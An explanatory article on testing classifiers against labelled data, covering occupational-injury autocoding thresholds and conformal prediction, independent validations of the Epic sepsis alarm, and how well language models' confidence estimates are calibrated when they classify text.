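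Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous reports. If the job title is "firefighter/paramedic", the coder has to choose between the code for firefighters and the code for paramedics, and the title favours neither. The national office found two reports with no reliable occupation code and left them out of that part of the test.

The next table shows how often each method matched the gold standard. The staff column is based on the codes originally recorded for these reports, which had already been through automatic consistency checks and state and national review.

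| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Body part | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |

With 1,000 reports, each figure has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points or less. For every kind of code, the neural network's lead over the next best method was too large to be due to chance. On average, it made 39% fewer errors than the manual process and 24% fewer than logistic regression.

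Common codes dominate these percentages. Measure also calculated a score that combines the sensitivity and positive predictive value for each code and gives every code equal weight. On events, the network scored 44 out of 100 and the staff 32, so both did much worse on rare events than their overall accuracy suggests.

### From a threshold to an error rate

The network codes reports better than people on average, but people may still do better on the strange or vague ones. The Bureau uses the network's code if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise a person codes the report.

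Labelled reports turn each possible threshold into a pair of numbers: the share of reports that the program would code alone, and its error rate on them. Statisticians in Britain use much the same pair. The ONS Data Science Campus' *Automated coding of Standard Industrial and Occupational Classifications (SIC/SOC)* calls the share above the threshold the "match rate" and reports it with the "matched accuracy". (ONS is the Office for National Statistics.)

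Suppose an agency has 1,000 reports with occupation codes checked by experts, and its staff had coded the same reports earlier. The numbers below are invented.

| Program's confidence | Reports | Program right | Staff right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 400 | 388 | 330 |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 176 | 140 |
| 60% to 80% | 200 | 140 | 124 |
| 40% to 60% | 120 | 58 | 60 |
| Below 40% | 80 | 18 | 32 |

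With a threshold of 80%, the program codes the 600 reports in the top two rows and gets 36 wrong, an error rate of 6%. Staff code the other 400 and get 216 right. Together they get 564 + 216 = 780 right, or 78%. The table below shows the results of the same calculation for other thresholds.

| Threshold | Share automated | Error rate on automated reports | Accuracy on all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
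| 95% | 40% | 3.0% | 74.4% |
| 80% | 60% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| 60% | 80% | 12.0% | 79.6% |
| 40% | 92% | 17.2% | 79.4% |
| None | 100% | 22.0% | 78.0% |

An agency could use this table to choose the threshold that gives the best overall quality. Measure's *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* describes trying every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the program's codes above it and human codes below it. In the example, the best threshold is 60%. Lowering the threshold from 80% to 60% gives the program 200 more reports. It gets 60 of them wrong, but staff got 76 of the same reports wrong.

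The US Census Bureau, which codes the jobs that people describe in its American Community Survey, relates its threshold to the error rate allowed for its clerks, which is at most 6%. *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models* (Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a threshold of 0.82 gives the bureau's new program an error rate of about 6%. The rate is well below 18% because most of the accepted answers have confidence far above the threshold. In the invented example, a 6% limit would lead to a threshold of 80%, and overall accuracy would be 1.6 points lower than with a threshold of 60%. Such a limit makes sense if an automated mistake is worse than a human one, for example because the program repeats it in thousands of reports. If all mistakes count the same, the limit wastes some of the program's advantage over the staff.

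The agency cannot determine the best threshold exactly from these labels. Thresholds of 60% and 40% differ by two correct reports out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The 3% error rate at the highest threshold comes from 12 mistakes in 400 reports, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7% to 5.2%. The agency also needs a separate set of labelled reports to test the threshold it picks.

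The Bureau can choose a threshold even if the classifier's confidence is poorly calibrated, because it can measure the true error rate at each threshold from labelled data. It matters more that confidence is usually higher for correct predictions than for wrong ones, since otherwise every threshold would have a similar error rate.

A threshold chosen on reports from 2011 may also be wrong for later years. Measure advises moving slowly, keeping people involved, and holding back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the program. That sample has to include reports on which the program is confident, because if staff see only the low-confidence reports, the agency gets no new labels for the cases that the program decides alone.

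### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels distort the error rates in such a table. If the program and the labeller make unrelated mistakes, and rarely choose the same wrong code, then

measured accuracy ≈ (1 − program's error rate) × (1 − label error rate)

Suppose the program is wrong on 3% of the reports above the threshold, and 5% of those reports have wrong labels. Measured accuracy is 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 92.2%, so the program appears to be wrong on 7.8% of reports. An agency with a 6% limit would reject the threshold, even though the true error rate is half that limit. Label errors distort the measurement most where the program is most accurate, because they make up most of the apparent errors there.

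The program's mistakes can also be related to those of staff, since it learns from codes they assigned. If staff often give a certain job title the wrong code, the program will learn to do the same, and anyone who checks it against staff codes will count the shared mistake as correct.

The Bureau's results suggest that both effects occurred. For occupation, logistic regression matched 80% of the recorded codes but only 75% of the gold standard. The recorded codes were right 68% of the time, so the model must have repeated a wrong staff code in at least about 12% of reports, even if it matched every correct one. For events, the model matched only 49% of the recorded codes but 61% of the gold standard. These comparisons are rough because the two tests used different samples and the later model had about five times as much training data.

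Better labels take longer to produce, but the Bureau needed only a small number of them. If three experts each coded the same 1,000 reports at five minutes per report, the work would take 250 hours, plus the time to settle disagreements, compared with more than 20,000 hours a year for coding the whole survey by hand.

### A list of codes instead of one

With a threshold, staff still have to code the difficult reports from scratch. Conformal prediction uses the same kind of labels to give them a short list of possible codes for each report, designed to contain the right code at a chosen rate. *An Uncertainty-aware Decision Support System* (2025) proposes this for accident reports from American mines.

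Suppose that the Bureau wants the right occupation to be on the list 90% of the time and has 999 labelled reports that it did not use in training. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on the 999 reports and note the probability it gives to the correct code in each, even where another code scored higher.
2. Sort these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 900th as the cutoff. With n labelled reports, the position is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. Say that the cutoff comes out at 6%.
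3. For each new report, list every code with a probability of at least 6%.

For the job title "firefighter/paramedic", the classifier might assign a probability of 52% to firefighter and 44% to paramedic, so a coder would see both. A clear report from a nurse might produce a single code. With a cutoff of 6%, a list can have at most 16 codes. Sometimes no code reaches the cutoff and the list is empty.

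The guarantee comes from a simple argument about ranks. Put the new report together with the 999 labelled ones and sort all 1,000 by the probability given to the correct code. If the new report comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place from 1st to 1,000th. Its correct code reaches the cutoff exactly when it is among the first 900, and the chance of that is 900/1,000, or 90%. (Ties can only raise the chance.)

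The argument holds even if the classifier is poor or its probabilities are not calibrated, although a poor classifier produces longer lists. Wieczorek (2023) explains in *Design-based conformal prediction* that the method needs only exchangeable sampling, meaning that every order of the 1,000 reports is equally likely. Labels from the 2011 survey would not meet that condition for a report from 2026 if jobs, injuries or the way employers describe them had changed.

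The 90% is also an average over repeated draws of both the labelled reports and the new one. For a given set of 999 labelled reports, the long-run rate will usually be between about 88% and 92%.

For reports with rare codes, the lists can miss the right code far more often than average. Suppose 95% of reports have common codes, and their lists contain the right one 93% of the time. The overall rate is still 90% if the lists for the other 5% contain the right code only a third of the time. The Bureau could calculate a separate cutoff for each code, but a 90% guarantee requires at least nine labelled reports per code. For 840 occupations, that is 7,560 reports even if every occupation appears equally often, and a random sample might miss some occupations entirely.

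Combining lists with a threshold causes a similar problem. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that lists may contain the right answer much less often among selected cases. Suppose that the program codes 600 of every 1,000 reports alone, and staff get lists for the other 400. If the lists for the 600 easy reports would have contained the right code 99% of the time, they account for 594 of the promised 900 successes. That leaves 306 for the 400 hard reports, or about 77%. The remedy is to set the threshold first and then calculate the cutoff using only labelled reports that fall below that threshold.

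A long list of scattered codes may also not help a coder much. Occupation codes form a hierarchy in which the first digits stand for broad groups. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2026) develops a version of the method that returns a branch of such a hierarchy, so an unclear report might get "some kind of health worker". This could suit injury reports, because the Bureau's 2017 network got the first two digits of the occupation right 90% of the time and the full code right 79% of the time.

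Whatever form the list takes, the method guarantees that it contains the code experts would have chosen, which may not be the correct one. If experts gave the wrong code to 5% of the labelled reports, the method treats those wrong codes as correct.

### Language models for the same work

Official code lists come with written definitions, so a general-purpose language model can assign codes without being trained on past reports. Statistical offices have tried this, and have also tried training such models further on their own data. They still judge the results against human coding.

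The Census Bureau further trained Llama, an openly available language model from Meta, on responses that clerks had coded in 2024. The resulting program went into use in late 2025 and gives both an industry and an occupation code, using only codes from the official lists. It can assign both codes to 52% of responses, up from 28% under the old program, which saves clerks about 500,000 cases a year. Beckhusen and colleagues list the need for a lot of high-quality coded data as a drawback of this method.

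The Office for National Statistics' *Survey Assist* describes a British pilot using Google's Gemini, which has not been trained on any of the office's data. Gemini looks up likely industry codes, asks the respondent a follow-up question if the answer is unclear, and then picks a code. The office compares the results with clerks' codes for thousands of responses. Clerks will not check individual codes once the tool is in regular use, so the office plans to keep running it on a fixed set of gold-standard responses, partly to detect changes when Google updates the model. Because the set is fixed, this check cannot detect changes in how people describe their jobs.

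*Transforming Zambia's Labour Force Survey using artificial intelligence* (Rossow, Edison and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models on 1,000 survey responses that officials at the Zambia Statistics Agency had coded. The best model gave the right occupation code 62.5% of the time, compared with about 51% for the interviewers who had collected the responses. The cheapest, GPT-5 Nano, cost about a dollar per 1,000 responses. The researchers chose 11 worked examples for the models' instructions after studying errors in early runs. They removed those 11 from the test, but the models may still do slightly worse on responses that nobody studied beforehand.

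Rossow and colleagues also found cases where they thought the language models were right and the officials' labels were wrong. In other cases, the models' labels reflected conditions typical of richer countries. Without labels from people who know Zambia, the researchers would have struggled to tell these two kinds of disagreement apart. The choice of coder also affects national statistics. In the 2022 survey, GPT-5 mini classified 32.8% of workers as being in service occupations, compared with 27.7% for the interviewers.

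*Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of coding without labelled training data. A language model used the official definitions of occupations to code 36,062 job descriptions from a health study in Asia, all of which people had also coded. The model matched the full human code 42.6% of the time. Human coding centres had agreed with one another on 51% to 56% of the study's jobs. Three older programs matched the human code only 18% to 26% of the time, although such programs typically reach 46% to 79% on data like their own training data.

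Agreement with the human codes varied widely between occupations. The language model matched 95% of the codes for primary school teachers but only 2% of those for bookkeepers, more than half of whom it placed in a neighbouring clerical group. The study's purpose was to estimate exposure to hazards at work, and many of the mistakes did not matter for this because neighbouring occupations often have similar hazards. Langezaal and colleagues converted the codes into exposures to 12 kinds of dust, fumes and chemicals, and for each exposure the model's codes gave the same result as the human codes for at least 90% of jobs. However, the model's codes missed the exposure in 27% of the jobs that involved aromatic solvents.

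## The Epic sepsis alarm: labels from one hospital test a vendor's model

The Bureau of Labor Statistics trained and tested its classifier on its own reports. When a hospital buys a classifier, the vendor has usually developed and tested it on other hospitals' patients. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan used their own hospital's records to test the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm already used in hundreds of US hospitals. The model ranked patients much less well than its vendor had reported, partly because the researchers and the vendor disagreed about who had sepsis and when it began.

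### An alarm inside the patient record

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used Epic Systems' software for patient records, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The sepsis alarm comes with that software. Its first version was a logistic regression that Epic developed on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Several times an hour, the model turns each patient's age, vital signs, laboratory results, medicines and other data into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alarm when the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Michigan's hospital set it at 6, within the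 range Epic suggested.

Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used the model. Epic's documents listed its AUROC as 0.76 to 0.83. The Michigan researchers described their study as the first independent validation.

### The Michigan study

The researchers studied 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met either of two definitions. The surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) requires treatment for a suspected infection and organ failure. The other definition requires a diagnosis code for sepsis, plus two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours of one another. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7%.

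For each stay, the researchers used the highest score before sepsis began. The AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.64. Calibration was also poor. The next table shows the results at the threshold of 6.

| | Score of 6 or more | Score below 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

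Sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. Fierce Healthcare also reports that 95% of patients without an alarm did not have sepsis, only slightly more than the 93% among all patients. An alarm raises a patient's estimated risk of sepsis from the overall rate of 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it only to 5.4%.

If each patient sets off at most one alarm, 88 of every 100 patients with an alarm do not have sepsis. The other 12 do, but 9 of them get timely antibiotics anyway. The alarm could make the most difference for the remaining 3, who do not. About 25 more patients with sepsis set off no alarm. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the missed patients still received timely antibiotics, which leaves about 10 who did not.

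A ward that responded every time a score reached the threshold could get many more false alarms than this. Staff would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one whose sepsis would begin within four hours, compared with 8 if they counted each patient once and looked for sepsis at any time in the stay.

### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning needed before use. It also argued that the alarm would probably have found 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) gives the fullest account of this reply.

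The choice of threshold cannot explain the low AUROC, because AUROC measures ranking across all thresholds. Raising the threshold would also have added to the 67% of cases that the alarm already missed. The study's 183 patients were among 6,971 with alarms, so staff would have had to check about 38 patients to find one of them. That might be worthwhile if each check took a nurse two minutes, but probably not if it required blood tests and a doctor's visit.

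Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. He said the two sides defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated their onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so the same illness may produce a sepsis code in one place and not in another. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised may have no code, so a test against billing codes would count an alarm for that patient as false, even though the alarm is meant to find such patients.

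### Three choices of timing, three definitions of sepsis

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the timing matters. The study used 77,582 stays at the same hospital and one definition of sepsis, but changed which of the model's scores were counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
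|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before staff ordered a test or treatment for suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model did better than Epic had reported when the evaluation included every score, but it ranked patients no better than chance when the evaluation included only the scores from before staff suspected sepsis. In 85% of sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test used in diagnosing sepsis) before the patient met the definition of sepsis. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so its score can rise because a doctor has already ordered them, a problem researchers call "label leakage".

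Part of the drop occurs because hospitals know less about patients early in their stay. Kamran and colleagues built a basic model that ignored doctors' orders, and its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, which suggests that it did rely on what staff had already worked out.

The definition of sepsis also affects the results, even when the patients and scores are the same. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern US. They labelled every encounter under three definitions: Sepsis-3, the usual definition in research; SEP-1, the basis for US reports on hospital quality; and Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition.

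| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 5 points |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 7 points |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 6 points |

The scores ranked patients best by the SEP-1 definition but were worst calibrated against it. No set of scores could be well calibrated against all three definitions. If a model's predicted risks averaged 2.9%, they would be right on average for Sepsis-3 and about two and a half times too high for SEP-1. A hospital that reads "well calibrated" in a vendor's document therefore needs to know which definition the vendor used.

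Even the ECE of 5 points is large when only 2.9% of encounters involve sepsis. Dutta and colleagues also warn that a score of 60 from the revised model does not mean a 60% risk. Staff who read it as a percentage would greatly overestimate the risk, because no more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis at any threshold.

### Checking predicted risks at a new hospital

An editorial published with the Michigan study, *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short* by Habib, Lin and Grant (2021), called for independent tests of such models before hospitals adopt them widely. Analysts usually start testing calibration with a calibration plot. They divide patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten, and plot the share of each group that developed the condition against the group's average predicted risk. If the model is well calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

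Two numbers summarise the most common ways of missing the diagonal. Both come from fitting a line to log-odds, where the log-odds of a risk p are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)):

actual log-odds = intercept + slope × predicted log-odds

Platt scaling fits this same curve, but here analysts use it to test a model rather than correct it. A perfectly calibrated model has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Analysts usually estimate the two separately, holding the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept so that it shows only whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall. The table gives invented examples of each failure. In the last two rows, a predicted risk of 10% is correct.

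| Predicted risk | 2% | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk, intercept of −0.69 | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Actual risk, slope of 0.5 | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| Actual risk, slope of 1.5 | 1% | 10% | 62% |

A negative intercept means the predicted risks are too high for most or all patients, and the whole curve lies below the diagonal. This can happen when a model moves to a hospital that has less sepsis or defines it more strictly. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, so the curve is flatter than the diagonal. Overfitting often causes this, because an overfitted model has learned patterns that held only for the patients used to develop it. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too cautious, and the curve is steeper than the diagonal.

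A hospital can correct the intercept and slope by refitting them to its own labels, but at Michigan this would have left the AUROC at 0.63. The calibration plot is still necessary because its curve can bend away from the diagonal in the middle even when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1.

### How many patients with sepsis a check needs

When a condition is rare, the precision of a check depends mostly on the number of patients who have it. An old rule of thumb is to include at least 100 patients with the condition and 100 without, and many statisticians want 200 of each for a calibration curve. Current guidance is to calculate the sample size instead of using a fixed number. Dutta and colleagues followed the method Riley and colleagues published in 2021, in which analysts choose the precision they want for each measure, calculate the sample size each requires, and use the largest.

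For the ratio of actual to predicted cases, the calculation is short:

cases needed ≈ (1 − prevalence) × (1.96 ÷ margin)²

At a prevalence of 7%, estimating the ratio to within 10% takes 0.93 × 19.6², or about 357 patients with sepsis. A hospital would need about 5,100 stays to find that many. The old minimum of 100 cases gives a margin of about 19%.

Estimating the slope can take more cases, especially if the model ranks patients poorly. Such a model gives most patients similar scores, which leaves little spread for fitting a line. If the predicted log-odds follow bell-shaped curves and prevalence is 7%, estimating the slope to within 0.2 takes about 100 cases for a model with an AUROC of 0.80 and nearly 500 for one with an AUROC of 0.63. The Michigan study had 2,552 cases, so its finding of poor performance was not due to a small sample.

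Small hospitals may have to wait a long time for enough cases. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, a US category for small rural hospitals, recorded 102 cases by the Sepsis-3 definition in five and a half months, but only 19 by SEP-1. At the SEP-1 rate, collecting 100 cases would take more than two years.

### When the alarm changes the labels

Staff who act on an alarm can change the outcomes that researchers later use to test it. An alarm can prompt a doctor to order a culture (a test for microbes in blood or another body fluid) and give antibiotics, and under Sepsis-3 a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a doctor does both.

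Suppose that 12 of every 100 patients with an alarm truly have sepsis. The alarm leads doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for many of the other 88, including 10 who have organ trouble from another cause, such as heart failure. Because of those orders, the 10 now meet the definition of sepsis, so the measured predictive value rises from 12% to 22% although the alarm is no better. The alarm can also lower its measured predictive value by prompting early treatment. If that treatment prevents organ failure in 4 of the 12 patients with real infections, those 4 never meet the definition, and the value falls from 12% to 8%.

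Recalibrating on such labels could harm patients. The 4 patients whom treatment protected would appear in the data with high scores and no sepsis. A model refitted to those data would predict lower risks for similar patients, who might then get no alarm. More labels would not solve this, because the treatment would affect the new labels in the same way.

Before using a model, hospitals can avoid the problem by recording its scores without showing them to staff, as Dutta and colleagues did. According to Kamran and colleagues, the 2021 Michigan study similarly left out stays in which the model could have sent staff an alarm. Once an alarm is in use, a hospital could turn it off for a random group of patients and compare their outcomes with everyone else's, though doctors may reasonably refuse if they believe the alarm saves lives.

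The same problem affects claims that an alarm reduces deaths. Dutta and colleagues describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced an alarm based on the first Epic model. The study identified sepsis from billing codes. If the alarm led staff to diagnose milder cases, deaths per diagnosed case would have fallen even if the alarm saved nobody.

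### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022) reports that Epic also changed its definition of sepsis to Sepsis-3. The new version combines many decision trees, and a hospital can train it on data from its own patients. The first version still did badly in independent tests. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it at two county emergency departments in Texas in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and found a sensitivity of 14.7% within a six-hour window and a median warning time of zero minutes.

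In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, each of which had trained it on local data. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis | AUROC | Threshold | Positive predictive value |
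|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and predictive values of 7% to 14%. The new version also depended less on what staff already knew. Its AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

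The thresholds show why each hospital needs its own labels. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of cases, while Emory needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients. The 60% excludes people who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. They made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all cases there.

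Staff at all four sites saw the new alarms during the study, so the alarms could have affected the labels. Wong and colleagues point out that sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels and that the sites had already been using alarms from the old version. The steady rates are somewhat reassuring, but they could also occur if false alarms added about as many labels as treatment removed by preventing cases. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is therefore useful support, as its AUROC of 0.89 lies within the range that Wong and colleagues found.

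However, easy cases raised that figure. In 68% of the encounters at Mass General Brigham, the patient went home from the emergency department, and very few of these patients had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75.

How researchers count alarms can make an even larger difference. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the new version silently on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, without training it on local data. With one score per stay, the AUROC was 0.86 and the predictive value 14.5%. They then checked every hour whether a patient with a recent high score developed sepsis within the next eight hours. By that measure, the AUROC was 0.62 and the predictive value 4%, or 24 false alarms for each true one.

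Hospitals often silence repeat alarms to avoid overloading staff. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alarm, the AUROC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms blocked later alarms that would have come just before sepsis began. A hospital that plans to silence repeat alarms should therefore test the model with the silencing in place.

In August 2025, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

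## Language models as classifiers without task training: how good their confidence is

Unlike Epic's sepsis model, a general-purpose language model can start classifying as soon as it is given a description of the classes. In one comparison on five sets of texts, the best model chose the right label about 80% of the time from instructions alone. Identifying its wrong answers is harder, because different ways of getting a confidence estimate from a language model often disagree.

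### Four sources of confidence

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every possible next token. To use the model as a classifier, a developer lists the classes in the instructions, adds the message to classify, and reads the label the model writes.

The most direct confidence comes from the token probabilities. A label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a shop's classes are "delivery", "refund request" and "refund status". For one message, the model gives 60% to "delivery" as the first token and 30% to "refund", and spreads the other 10% over words that start no label, such as "Answer". After "refund", it gives 50% to "request" and 40% to "status". The labels then have probabilities of 60%, 30% × 50% = 15% and 30% × 40%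 = 12%. These add up to 87%, and dividing by that total gives "delivery" a confidence of 69%.

Another reasonable formula gives a very different number. Long labels tend to get low probabilities, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1. Some developers compensate by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which for a two-token label is the square root of the product. The confidence in "Delivery" is then only 45%, although the model's output is the same.

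Developers can also ask the model to state its confidence, as a number from 0 to 100 or with a phrase such as "very confident". This works with every model, including those whose providers hide the token probabilities. But the stated confidence is also text the model generates, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the probability the model gave to the label.

Repeated sampling needs no access to probabilities either. The developer runs the same instructions several times with some randomness and uses the share of runs that produced the most common label as the confidence. In effect, this estimates the token probabilities from a small sample and loses much of their detail. With two one-token labels, a sampling temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A label with a probability of 95% then rises to 99.7%, and ten runs will all agree 97% of the time.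 Labels at 95% and at 99.9% will therefore usually both get a confidence of 100%.

The P(True) method prompts the model to judge whether a label it has already chosen is correct. The confidence is the probability of the token "True" compared with that of "False", so the length of the label no longer matters.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. Testing one therefore doesn't show whether the other is well calibrated.

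### What later training does to token probabilities

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text by reducing its log loss. If 70% of the texts with a certain beginning continue with "yes", the average log loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, so pretraining rewards accurate probabilities.

Companies then train the model further to follow instructions and to give answers that people prefer. Such training often works by reward. Suppose that "yes" is right in 70% of similar cases and a right answer earns one point. A model that answers "yes" with probability p earns on average

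0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4 × p

This is highest when p is 1, so the training pushes the model towards always answering "yes". The token probability of "yes" is then close to 100%, even though that answer is right only 70% of the time.

According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, language models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less so after the training that follows, even when their accuracy improves. They also note that most benchmarks reward guessing, because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. OpenAI documented the loss of calibration in its report on GPT-4, but Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

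Reasoning before the answer distorts token probabilities in another way. If a model's reasoning ends with "therefore the answer is C", the model gives "C" a probability near 1 when it then states its answer, however doubtful the earlier steps were. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when comparing token probabilities with stated confidence. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, tested Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, with and without reasoning. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.62 without reasoning and 0.53, little better than chance, with it.

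### Eleven open models on five tasks

In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared all four sources of confidence on the same texts. They used eleven models that anyone can download: Google's Gemma 4 E2B, E4B and 31B; Meta's Llama 3.2 1B and 3B; and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B, 14B and 32B, and Qwen 3.5 4B and 9B. The number before each B is roughly the model's size in billions of parameters. All eleven are weaker than the leading commercial models and probably much smaller. The eleven models answered without step-by-step reasoning.

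The texts were requests to a bank (77 classes), requests to a digital assistant (151), newsgroup posts (20), film reviews (5) and factual claims (3). The next table gives averages over the five datasets and nine of the models, leaving out the two Llama models, which got only about 25% and 49% of the labels right.

| Source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
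| Token probabilities, whole label | 72.3% | 0.76 | 22.3 points | 0.232 |
| Token probabilities, averaged over the tokens where labels differ | 72.3% | 0.75 | 18.5 points | 0.211 |
| Token probabilities, letters in place of labels | 68.3% | 0.77 | 24.7 points | 0.254 |
| P(True) | 72.4% | 0.74 | 22.7 points | 0.235 |
| Stated number | 72.2% | 0.66 | 21.2 points | 0.231 |
| Stated phrase | 72.3% | 0.64 | 15.0 points | 0.202 |
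| Ten samples | 72.4% | 0.57 | 25.4 points | 0.255 |

Across all the variants Cook and Song tried, methods based on token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and sampling. The formula for combining tokens hardly affected the ranking of answers, but it changed the calibration error by several points.

None of the methods was well calibrated on average. The answers were right 72% of the time, so assuming that every answer was right would have given an ECE of about 28 points. Using the token probabilities for whole labels reduced this only to 22 points, and the average confidence from those probabilities could have been as high as 95%.

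Replacing the labels with letters made the model much faster, because it had to compute only one token per message, but lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Cook and Song found a better way to save time by scoring a label only at the tokens where it differs from other labels. In the shop example, "refund" narrows the choice to two labels and the next word decides between them, so any later words in the label can be skipped. This removed 88% to 96% of the steps on the three datasets with the most classes and gave nearly the same results.

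Cook and Song used one set of instructions for each method and dataset, so their results don't show how much the wording matters.

### Well calibrated but badly ranked

The stated phrases had the lowest calibration error but ranked answers worse than any of the token scores. To see how both can happen, suppose a model sorts 1,000 messages and gets 720 right, and the shop records two kinds of confidence for each message.

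| Source | Confidence | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated phrase | 80% | 900 | 660 |
| Stated phrase | 60% | 100 | 60 |
| Token probability | 99% | 500 | 450 |
| Token probability | 90% | 500 | 270 |

The phrases have a lower ECE than the token probabilities (6 points versus 22.5), but also a lower AUROC (0.53 versus 0.72). The model outputs "very confident" for nearly every input, and the value assigned to that phrase, 80%, happens to be near the overall accuracy of 72%.

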